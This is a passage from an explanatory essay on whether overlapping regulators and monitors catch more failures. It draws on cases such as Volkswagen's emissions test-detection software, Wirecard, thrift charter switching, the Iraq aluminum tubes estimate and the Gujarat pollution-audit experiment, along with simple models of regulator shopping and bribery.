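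State regulators disputed the study. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that they objected to some of the data and to two of the four researchers working in the Federal Reserve System. That is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't explain why the FDIC, a separate agency, was also tougher than the states. The researchers made their conclusion more cautious before publication. In the 2013 manuscript, they wrote that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" how well regulation works, but in the journal version (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) they wrote only that it "may" do so.

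### How Volkswagen passed two regulators' tests

Two regulators checked Volkswagen's diesel cars, but both relied on the same kind of evidence. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) enforces California's own emissions limits. Volkswagen's cars met both agencies' limits in laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds.

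The cars had software that detected official tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during those tests. On the road, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars sold since 2008, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

At this stage, the second regulator barely improved the chance of detection. It had its own staff and legal powers, but the software could recognize both regulators' tests. This was a common-cause failure, and a third regulator running the same laboratory test would have passed the cars too.

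The discovery came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test European diesel cars sold in the United States. The engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. CARB also tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. The engineers' report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, but Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, later named the models in a presentation.

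| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the federal limit | In CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | Below the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Below the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route | Not tested |

The engineers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, mostly on highways. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches in cruise control.

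The obvious innocent explanations did not fit the results well. None of the cars showed a fault code. Diesel engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides after a cold start, but only the laboratory test included one, which should have lowered the road results relative to the laboratory's. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the same routes, which suggested that a diesel car could do so in ordinary driving.

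Even so, Thompson and colleagues accused nobody of cheating in their summary, and they warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars. Their caution was sensible because the BMW also had a high reading on the mountain route, and treating any high reading as proof of cheating would have implicated BMW too. A large gap between road and laboratory results was still a reason to investigate further.

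The project was small and could easily have missed the Volkswagens. Thiruvengadam lists a proposed budget of about $194,000, with several options, and an award of about $69,000. He notes that "serendipity played a major role". If the engineers had obtained three other models, the software might have gone undetected for years longer.

### How an anomaly became an admission

EPA and CARB, unlike the university, could make Volkswagen explain the measurements, and both opened investigations. They had considerable leverage, because Volkswagen could not legally sell a new model without an EPA certificate, and a car with such software could not qualify for one. After both agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted to their staff what it had done. A later letter from CARB (2015) to the company dates the admission to September 3, 2015, almost sixteen months after the university's report.

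On September 18, EPA issued a notice of violation and CARB sent its own compliance letter. Thiruvengadam said that ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and CARB "carried the torch". CARB's executive officer likewise credited the "dogged investigations" of its laboratory staff. The second regulator was therefore useful here mainly for pursuing a warning that came from elsewhere. But EPA and CARB made their demand together, so we can't know whether EPA alone would have got the same admission.

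The agencies then changed how they tested cars. On September 25, EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its compliance programs, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. CARB ran new screening tests alongside the standard ones on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, which had larger, 3.0-liter engines. On November 2, both agencies made a second set of allegations, about 3.0-liter cars from model years 2014 to 2016.

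In response, Volkswagen and Audi officials told the agencies that the issue affected all their 3.0-liter diesels from model years 2009 to 2016, as CARB (2015) reported that month. The September admission had covered only the 2.0-liter cars. The regulators had supervised the larger engines for years without noticing the problem, then found it within weeks of changing their method.

### Counting what nobody caught

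People know about the Volkswagen case because somebody caught the company. If ICCT had not paid for road tests, or if the software had recognized those too, there would have been no scandal. A collection of such cases will always make overlapping monitors look good, because it leaves out the ones they all missed. Official inquiries into disasters have the opposite bias, since they usually begin after every monitor has missed something or nobody has acted on a warning. A government can't use either kind of case to work out what share of failures its monitors catch.

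Many cases can go undetected. When the ICCT later examined tests of older European diesels that had passed official approval, it found "suspicious" levels of nitrogen oxides in 77 to 100 percent of tests and vehicle averages. These figures include only cases the new analysis could recognize, and a suspicious reading does not prove that a manufacturer cheated.

The bank study has less of this bias because it followed banks whether or not they got into trouble. It also covered banks that supervisors believed to be sound, since a bank could stay in the rotation only if its last rating was 1 or 2. But most of the banks were small, and the data end in 2010. The study compared how strict the examiners were and did not report how many unsound banks both supervisors had missed.

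Researchers could use the same kind of records to make a rough count of how many failed banks in the rotation had received good ratings from both supervisors at their most recent examinations. If state examiners had missed 40 percent of the banks that later failed, federal examiners had missed 20 percent, and their misses were independent, both would have missed about 8 percent. A much higher figure would suggest that the two supervisors shared blind spots.

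The count would still be imperfect. The two examinations would usually be a year or more apart, and a bank that was sound at the first could be in trouble by the second. Some unsound banks also survive by luck or disappear in a merger before anyone discovers how weak they are.

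## When does overlap produce gaps, lax oversight or ignored warnings?

Both of Volkswagen's American regulators knew they were responsible for checking its cars, and the bank examiners had a schedule for taking turns. Agencies that share a field are often less sure who is responsible. They can miss a problem that none of them treats as its own, a company can choose the agency that suits it, and an agency that notices something can fail to persuade others that have not. Even competent, hardworking monitors can fail in these ways because of how the government has organized them.

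### Fields with both overlap and gaps

A legislature that divides a field between two agencies decides whether both may act on the same matters and whether the two together cover the whole field. The law professor Jacob Gersen set out this scheme in a 2006 article, *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, and restated it in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2013).

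| | Agencies cover the whole field | Agencies leave part of it out |
|---|---|---|
| **No shared authority** | Every matter has exactly one agency | Some matters have one agency, others have none |
| **Some shared authority** | Every matter has one agency or two | Some matters have two agencies, others may have none |

The gap in the bottom right cell is easy to miss, because people who see two agencies working in a field tend to assume that it is well covered. Gersen adds that it will usually be unclear how large such a gap is, or even whether it exists.

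Suppose two independent monitors each catch 80 percent of the failures within their authority, but 10 of every 100 failures occur where neither has authority. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.96, or about 86 percent, of all failures. Adding a third such monitor with the same authority raises this to 89 percent. Extending one original monitor's authority to cover the gap instead raises it to 94 percent. This comparison understates the value of closing the gap, since a company with something to hide can move its business there.

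Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, note that critics called American financial regulation before 2008 both duplicative, because several federal agencies could regulate the same institution or product, and inadequate, because it left some nonbank financial companies unregulated.

Some gaps result from attempts to save money. Lee (2019) describes a strategy that lowers an agency's internal coordination costs but leaves regulatory gaps, which can lead to crises or controversies. The agency saves money every year, but the harm from a gap may not appear for a decade and may fall on others.

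A failure can also go unaddressed when the law gives two agencies full authority over it. Freeman and Rossi point out that an agency sharing responsibility can blame the others when a program fails, which makes it easier to do nothing. Members of Congress can similarly claim credit for what goes well and blame the agencies that other committees oversee for what doesn't.

### Wirecard and its two examiners

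The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after announcing that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. Two bodies had been responsible for checking its published accounts. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a small private-law body, examined companies first. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, could take over if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

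In its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities markets regulator, investigated what had gone wrong in the supervision of Wirecard. ESMA recounts that newspapers and other critics had repeatedly accused the company of fraud, money laundering or a lack of transparency since 2005. In February 2019, after the Financial Times reported suspicious accounting in Singapore, BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, asked FREP, the country's financial reporting enforcement panel, to examine the company. FREP had still not finished when Wirecard collapsed sixteen months later.

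ESMA found that BaFin and FREP understood their roles differently when accounts might be fraudulent. FREP did not think it had the powers or staff to investigate fraud, and BaFin waited for FREP's result. Each had a defensible view of its own role, but neither looked for the money. Strict confidentiality rules may also have stopped them from exchanging relevant information, according to EU Reporter, which reproduced ESMA's findings. ESMA also found poor coordination between teams within BaFin, so part of the gap was inside a single agency.

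Germany responded by removing one of the monitors. Since January 2022, BaFin alone has examined companies' accounts, with stronger investigative powers. ESMA reviewed the case again in its *Follow-up Report to the fast-track peer review* (2024), and Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke* describes ESMA's verdict as a success with some imperfections. ESMA still wanted BaFin to be more clearly independent of the German government and to have stricter disclosure rules for its employees' share dealings.

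The review of procedures is decent evidence that the reform fixed the confusion over who should act, but weaker evidence about detection, because it cannot show how many frauds BaFin is missing now. The private panel had added little in this case, but without it, frauds that BaFin misses are more likely to stay undetected.

### Merging agencies or making them cooperate

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies usually cures gaps. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined activities from more than forty agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. Jurisdictional disputes over drug trafficking persisted, and GAO warned that the arrangements could lead to duplicate investigations and endanger officers. A merger often turns a dispute between agencies into one between departments of the same agency, which is harder for outsiders to see.

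Congress also rarely agrees to mergers. After the 2008 financial crisis, it rejected proposals to combine the main securities regulator with the main futures regulator, and Doran notes that the 2010 reform law added new agencies and programs to the existing ones.

Freeman and Rossi therefore prefer to keep agencies separate and make them coordinate. Congress or the president can require one agency to consult another, encourage written agreements between them, or have them make rules jointly. Their best example is the joint standards for cars that the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote after decades of working mostly apart. The agencies pooled data and checked each other's estimates of costs and benefits. The traffic agency revised several parts of its model using the other's research, but both agencies kept their own models. For monitoring,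 keeping separate models is the most attractive part of the arrangement, because two models that share some inputs can still produce different results.

Agreements between agencies don't guarantee good oversight or coordination on their own. Freeman and Rossi quote a newspaper count of 71 such agreements on food safety, a field that GAO still criticized for inconsistent oversight and ineffective coordination. Many agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what each agency has promised to do. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that a statute requiring agencies to coordinate may blur who in the executive branch is accountable.

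*When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites research showing that the average American law gives authority to almost three executive agencies, and that agencies start most joint policymaking without being formally required to. Agencies that cooperate voluntarily will probably coordinate on problems they already know they share. The Wirecard case suggests that agreements between agencies should also specify who must act when a warning falls outside everyone's usual duties, though there is little evidence on whether such clauses work.

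### When one approval is enough

A gap leaves a company with no supervisor. Regulator shopping lets it choose the most lenient of several bodies that could approve it.

Suppose each approver has a 0.2 probability of wrongly approving an unsafe product, and the manufacturer can apply to each in turn until one approves. If the approvers err independently, the product has a 36 percent chance of reaching the market with two approvers, 49 percent with three, and 67 percent with five. This is the all rule for alarms, under which every monitor must object to stop a product, so each added approver weakens oversight.

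In practice the manufacturer usually knows which approvers are lenient, so it doesn't need to apply to all of them. The strict approvers then never see the product, and making them stricter has no effect. If approvers also depend on fees, the strict ones lose customers and may relax their standards to win them back. A second approver can therefore do harm because the manufacturer can choose between the two, whereas a second inspector with the power to object would be useful.

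### Lenders that chose their supervisor

Before the 2008 crisis, an American mortgage lender could pick its main federal supervisor by picking its legal form. Savings institutions, known as thrifts, answered to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which got most of its funding from fees the thrifts paid. Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, gave up its national bank charter in March 2007 and moved to the OTS.

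Two other large lenders supervised by the OTS failed in 2008, IndyMac in July and Washington Mutual in September, the latter in the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate subcommittee later reported that Washington Mutual had supplied between 12 and 15 percent of the agency's revenue. That gave the agency an obvious reason to keep the bank happy. But thrifts specialized in mortgages, and mortgage lenders under other supervisors also did badly, so the failures alone don't show how much of the damage lax supervision caused.

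Washington Mutual had a second monitor in the FDIC, which insured its deposits and had reason to worry about it. In 2010 the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC reported that the FDIC had seen more risk in the bank than the OTS did, and that the OTS had resisted its requests for access and its view that the bank deserved a worse rating. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a bank posed a heightened risk before its own examiners could go in to look for evidence of risk.

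Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that banks could play regulators off against each other because the regulators had distinct authority, and that more overlap might have prevented this. This seems right for charter switching. Once Countrywide had moved to the OTS, its former supervisor could no longer object to what the bank did. If both regulators had kept full powers over Countrywide, it would have gained much less by moving.

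Overlap doesn't help if a lenient agency can restrain a strict one, so the second agency needs the power to investigate and act without the first one's consent. Freeman and Rossi cite reports that large banks appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. These appeals appear to have undermined the FDIC's efforts to modify mortgages and resolve failing banks.

Congress abolished the OTS in the 2010 reform law, divided its duties among the remaining bank regulators, and restricted charter switching by banks already in trouble with their supervisors. The FDIC also gained wider access to banks through a new agreement that year. These changes address the right weaknesses, but there is no clean test of them because the mortgage boom that made lenient supervision so profitable had ended before they took effect.

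### One country's stamp for all of Europe

European car approval worked similarly. A manufacturer could take a new model to the approval authority of any EU member state, and a single approval let it sell the car in all of them. The manufacturer also paid the technical service that tested the car, and some of these services competed for the work across borders.

Although the EU system included 28 countries, each car model had only one real monitor, which the manufacturer had chosen. The other authorities could test a car afterwards, but they could not withdraw an approval that another country had issued.

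A second regulator may find something suspicious but be unable to act on it directly, as happened in a dispute over Fiat. In 2016 German officials tested Fiat diesels that Italy had approved, and concluded that the emissions controls cut back after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official laboratory test, which lasted about 20. Italy replied that the cars complied with the rules, and Fiat denied any wrongdoing. Germany could not revoke the Italian approval, so it complained to the European Commission, which opened legal proceedings against Italy in 2017.

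Under EU rules that have applied since September 2020, national authorities must check cars already on sale, with at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles registered in the previous year. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU, and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Manufacturers may still choose where to apply for approval, and one approval is enough to put a car on the market, but the Commission and other national authorities can now do more after a car is approved.

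New diesel cars have become much cleaner on the road since the late 2010s, but this is poor evidence that the new approval system works. The EU began adding road tests to the approval process in 2017, three years before the wider reform. The road tests gave every authority a better method, and would probably have helped even if manufacturers' choice of approver had stayed the same.

### A third rating agency

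Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually chooses and pays them, so they resemble approvers competing for customers. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the American market for corporate ratings. From the 1990s a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, faster in some industries than in others.

Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default. Higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer, but the weaker prediction of defaults suggests that the quality of the ratings declined.

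Bae, Kang and Wang disputed this result in 2015. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were going to rise anyway. It is therefore uncertain whether a third agency lowers standards in general, but the possibility is serious enough to make more competition a doubtful remedy for bad ratings.

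The rules for combining ratings can also make a third agency useful to borrowers. Many investment rules use the lower rating when a bond has two and the middle one when it has three, so a third rating can improve a bond's official status but never worsen it. If Moody's considers a bond too risky for cautious investors and Standard & Poor's disagrees, the bond doesn't qualify as safe enough. A favorable rating from Fitch would then make it qualify, while an unfavorable one would change nothing.

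Taking the choice away from the supervised party is a more promising remedy. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested it in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. In a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck part of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment achieved by itself, but it is still much better evidence than exists for the banking or car reforms.

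### The aluminum tubes

A warning can fail even when a monitor gets the right answer and tells the right people. In October 2002, a few months before the United States invaded Iraq, the American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. One of its main arguments concerned Iraq's attempt to buy about 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. The agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for.

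The CIA believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to produce material for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employ the government's centrifuge specialists, thought this unlikely. The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, but they matched the size and alloy of tubes Iraq had already used for artillery rockets. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted this analysis.

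The Energy Department disputed the purpose of the tubes but still accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. The State Department's bureau went further in its dissent and said the evidence did not make a compelling case for an "integrated and comprehensive approach to acquire nuclear weapons". It also considered reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

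The estimate recorded these disagreements. Its summary attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies", briefly noted the Energy Department's objection, and gave the State Department bureau's alternative view separately. But the headline judgment was that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The unclassified public version said only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were meant for conventional weapons, and omitted that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts.

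Relying on what "most agencies" believed amounts to a majority vote, which is a poor method here because it gives every agency equal weight on a question that only a few of them could judge. Following the specialists would not have neatly settled the question either, because there were specialists on both sides. The Army's intelligence center for ground weapons, which was supposed to know about rockets, wrongly advised that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets.

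After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that the tubes had been part of a nuclear program, which Iraq had ended in 1991. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's key judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, and that the evidence on the tubes had pointed to rockets. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar conclusion in 2005 and criticized the Army center's advice in particular.

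On the tubes, overlap worked as Landau hoped. Agencies with different expertise examined the same evidence, and one of them found the mistake. The warning was lost when the agencies merged their views into one judgment. But on chemical and biological weapons, the State Department's bureau joined the others in wrongly concluding that Iraq had them. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one unreliable informant, known as Curveball, so agreement among the agencies added little evidence that the laboratories existed.

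Congress responded in 2004 with a law that created a director of national intelligence and called for more analysis of alternative explanations. Under later standards, analysts had to explain their uncertainty and address competing views. The 2007 estimate on Iran gives some sign of change. Its published summary said that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, but also named the Energy Department as one of two bodies with only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program. Whether estimates have become more accurate is much harder to establish because many of the judgments remain secret.

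A stronger remedy is to require an agency that receives a warning to answer it. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies planning major projects must consult the government's wildlife agencies. They may in principle reject the advice, but doing so exposes them to penalties and makes a defeat in court more likely. Freeman and Rossi quote the Supreme Court's observation that such advice has a "powerful coercive effect". This is good evidence that agencies take a warning more seriously when ignoring it has legal consequences. But a mistaken warning can then nearly amount to a veto, so the duty to answer suits grave or irreversible dangers better than routine ones.

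### The burden of many overseers

Each additional monitoring agency asks questions, requests documents and sets deadlines. The staff who respond are often the ones who would otherwise be running the service or fixing its faults.

Schillemans and Bovens (2011), in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, trace this dispute to an argument between the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer in the early 1940s, before Landau's article. Finer wanted a clear hierarchy in which politicians set goals and punish officials who depart from them. Friedrich thought government had become too large and complex for that, and that officials now made important policy choices themselves. He wanted them to answer to professional standards and their own sense of responsibility, with additional checks alongside the hierarchy. Schillemans and Bovens ask whether the resulting redundancy leads to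 overload.

In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public-private partnerships in China, contracts under which companies help provide public infrastructure or services. Contractors faced higher compliance costs where bureaucratic redundancy was greater, although the relationship was not linear. Contracts with higher compliance costs were more likely to be terminated. Both results held after the researchers controlled for political and economic factors.

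The additional oversight may still have been justified. The study measured what redundancy cost the contractors, but judging it fairly also requires knowing how much fraud or bad construction it prevented. Some of the terminated contracts may have deserved to end. Redundant offices may also be more common where projects are already complicated, in which case costs would be higher there even if the offices did little harm.

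Xiong and colleagues found that reforms such as reducing the number of jurisdictions involved and centralizing legislation could weaken the effect. Freeman and Rossi describe a lighter approach, in which nine federal agencies agreed on a lead agency and a single environmental record for approving power lines across federal land. Companies no longer have to go through a separate procedure with each agency in turn.

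If all nine agencies rely on a single record, however, one false figure in it can mislead them all. It would be safer for them to share only routine paperwork, such as addresses, ownership and site plans, and for each to collect its own evidence on the few questions where a mistake would be serious. The company would still have to answer some questions more than once, but only where a second answer might reveal something.

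## Are several monitors harder for an industry to capture than one?

Collecting separate evidence works well when a company answers honestly, but a company with something to hide may try to capture its monitors instead. A captured monitor serves the party it should be watching, and the simplest way to capture one is with a bribe.

### Who has to be bribed

Suppose a firm gains S = $10 million by hiding a violation that three monitors have found. The monitors' lowest prices for keeping quiet, which depend on their scruples and their fear of getting caught, are $3 million, $5 million and $8 million. How much the firm must spend depends on the alarm rule.

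| Alarm rule | Whom the firm must bribe | Lowest total price | Worth paying to gain $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor can expose the firm | All three | $16 million | No |
| Two of the three must raise an alarm | The two cheapest | $8 million | Yes |
| All three must raise an alarm | The cheapest | $3 million | Yes |

Adding a fourth monitor that could be bribed for $1 million would raise the total in the top row to $17 million and cut the total in the bottom row to $1 million. More monitors therefore make bribery harder if any one of them can expose the firm, and easier if the firm needs only one favorable finding, as in regulator shopping.

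Monitors can also demand more than the lowest bribe they would accept. If the firm has already paid two of them, the third can still ruin the firm, and can demand nearly the whole $10 million because the firm can't recover the earlier bribes. If each of n monitors holds out for a share h of S, bribery is unprofitable once nh exceeds 1. Three monitors that each want 40 percent would demand $12 million in total. The firm could promise to pay the monitors only after all of them had kept quiet for a year, but no court would enforce that promise, so they would have to trust a firm they know is dishonest.

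Approaching more monitors is also riskier. If each has a 30 percent chance of reporting the offer, a firm that approaches three has about a 66 percent chance of being reported.

The any-one rule exposes honest firms to extortion, because a corrupt monitor can threaten to report a violation that never happened. With three corrupt monitors, an innocent firm might have to pay three times. A government can limit this by requiring evidence and letting firms appeal, though appeals also help guilty firms.

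### Officials who compete for bribes

If only one official can issue a license, that official can demand a bribe even from someone entitled to it. Ryvkin and Serra (2014) credit the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman with being the first to argue, in 1978, that overlapping jurisdictions would remove this power, because the applicant could go to another official. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny later argued that such competition would push the bribe down to zero.

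That is a good result if the applicant deserves the license. But competition also benefits the owner of a factory with blocked fire exits. If any of three inspectors can sign the safety certificate, the owner pays only what the least demanding inspector wants, so an undeserved certificate becomes cheaper. Competition may also make officials lazier, since applicants tired of waiting will go to another office instead of complaining to the official's superior.

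Rose-Ackerman later suggested that overlapping officials could also help against dishonest applicants, who might have to bribe all of them. This works only if the other officials can reopen a case after one has approved it. If a government let any office issue a license and every office challenge one, honest applicants would benefit from the competition, and dishonest ones would have to bribe every office. The European rules for approving cars have moved in this direction since 2020.

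### Splitting what the regulators know

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) modeled regulators who would all take bribes to stay silent if they gained from it. They found that dividing tasks and information among several such regulators can protect against capture because each has less discretion to abuse.

A small example shows one way this can work. Suppose a water company may have one or both of two secrets: a cheap source of water and a cheap labor contract. The government would lower the company's permitted prices if it knew about either. For a company with only one secret, hiding it is worth $10 million. For a company with two, hiding both is worth $30 million, but if one comes out, hiding the other is worth only $10 million.

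A single regulator who discovers both secrets knows that the company would pay up to $30 million for silence. Suppose instead that one regulator examines the water source and another examines the labor contract, and neither knows what the other has found. A company with one secret would pay at most $10 million, so a regulator who wants to be sure the company accepts can't ask for more, even though a company with two secrets might have paid more. Together, the two regulators collect at most $20 million, so the government can keep them honest with rewards totaling $20 million instead of $30 million.

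Laffont and Martimort note that this conclusion holds as long as regulators make only safe offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. In the example, a regulator who thought that most companies had a second secret might instead risk asking for nearly $20 million.

The protection also disappears if the regulators collude. Once they compare what they know and bargain together, they can ask for the full $30 million, as a single regulator could. But monitors have to compare findings to catch each other's mistakes. It is probably safest for each to publish its findings, or file them with a third party, before it sees the other's. The industry can then no longer pay either one to hide what it found, so they can compare findings freely.

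Splitting information in this way also differs from redundancy because only one regulator sees each secret, and if that regulator takes a bribe, nobody else can reveal it. If both regulators could see both secrets, the company would have to bribe both, but each would know exactly what its silence was worth. Overlap is better if at least one regulator is likely to be honest, because that one can expose everything, while splitting helps most when the government can't count on any of them to be honest.

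### Agencies with one industry and agencies with several

The law professor Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that lawmakers influence an agency's later decisions when they choose whether it will regulate one industry or several. An agency that regulates a single industry hears mostly from that industry, and its budget may depend on the industry's survival. If an agency regulates several industries with conflicting interests, each has a reason to object when the agency favors another.

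A government that creates a separate monitor for every industry may therefore have many agencies that are each easy to capture. Two monitors with different main duties are more promising, because one industry is unlikely to dominate both. Washington Mutual's main supervisor dealt only with savings institutions, whereas the FDIC, which insured deposits at banks of every kind, was more worried about Washington Mutual.

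Rivalry between industries doesn't always prevent capture, though. The Interstate Commerce Commission regulated American railroads and, from 1935, the trucking companies that competed with them. For decades its rules limited price competition in both industries, at the expense of businesses that shipped goods, until Congress loosened the rules in 1980. If all the industries an agency hears from can gain at the public's expense, they may find it easier to share the gains than to fight over them.

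### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The strongest experimental evidence on captured monitors comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of pollution audits in Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator.

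The formal safeguards were strict. An auditor could lose its certification for false reports, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost an estimated 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

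The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
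- In the second year, they paid the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The researchers also had some plants under the old system rechecked, without telling the auditors that this might happen. At these plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from how the researchers hired, paid and checked the auditors, not from finding more honest people.

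In response, the plants' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, since truthful reports were most likely to lead to punishment for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

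The second measurements bear most directly on redundancy, because the colleges duplicated a fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places and in the same way. If each reading was selected for checking independently, an auditor who faked ten readings would have about an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked. The colleges also had little reason to please the plants, because their own certification covered a different class of plant.

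The experiment can't isolate the effect of the second measurements, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. The improvement might have come mainly from assigning auditors at random, since a plant could no longer replace an auditor who gave it a bad report. To separate the effects, researchers would need some plants with only the second measurements and others with every change except them.

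There are also good reasons to think the parts depended on each other. Without checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay without auditing any better. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in work even with some checks. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but they did not randomize it separately, so this evidence is weaker.

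The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. A plant that expects to deal with the same checkers for twenty years has much more reason to get to know them. Drawing the checkers from a large pool and changing them often would probably delay collusion, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Going around a blocked institution in Brazil

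Brazil has tried using overlapping agencies to fight corruption on a much larger scale, though without a control group. Carson and Prado (2016), in *Using institutional multiplicity to address corruption as a collective action problem*, start from why a system in which bribery is normal is hard to reform. An official who refuses bribes gives up money without changing much, and the superior who should punish those who accept them may be taking bribes as well.

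Their proposed answer is "institutional multiplicity", or several institutions whose functions overlap, duplicate each other or compete. A post on the Global Development Institute's blog, which explains their argument, acknowledges that this can also lead to inefficiency and conflict. Multiplicity helps against corruption because nobody has to wait for reformers to fix a captured body before acting. If one route is blocked, people can try another, according to a policy brief from Brazil4Africa.

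Mota Prado and Carson, in *Brazilian Anti-Corruption Legislation and its Enforcement*, describe how Brazil's national audit court and comptroller general both oversaw public spending, alongside journalists and civil society groups. The federal police, the public prosecutors and the comptroller general could all investigate. Mota Prado and Carson argue that this duplication made the bodies more effective together, because they could compete, cooperate and make up for one another's failures.

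In Brazil, only the courts could punish corruption, and they did so badly. Prado, Carson and colleagues report in *The Brazilian Clean Company Act* that oversight and investigation improved significantly over two decades, but that holding corrupt people legally accountable improved very little. They suggest that the courts' monopoly on punishment partly explains the difference.

A single weak stage can leave most corrupt deals unpunished, even when agencies overlap at the other stages. Suppose two independent bodies at the oversight stage each catch 80 percent of corrupt deals, and two investigators each succeed in 80 percent of the cases that reach them. Overlap raises the success rate at each stage from 80 to 96 percent. If the courts then punish only a tenth of the proven cases, about 9 percent of corrupt deals end in punishment, compared with about 6 percent if there were one body at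 each stage. Weak punishment can also make the earlier stages less effective, because investigators have less reason to spend years on a case that is unlikely to end in punishment.

Brazil also tried to bypass the courts. Its Clean Company Act of August 2013 relied on administrative penalties for companies. Prado and Carson thought it looked promising because it copied the earlier reforms.

In March 2014, police in the southern city of Curitiba began an investigation known as Lava Jato, or Car Wash. It eventually showed that large construction companies had fixed contracts with Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, and bribed its executives and leading politicians. Police, prosecutors and tax officials worked on it together, with help from abroad. Courts convicted powerful businessmen and politicians, and in 2016 the construction group Odebrecht and an affiliate agreed to pay at least $3.5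 billion to the authorities in Brazil, Switzerland and the United States.

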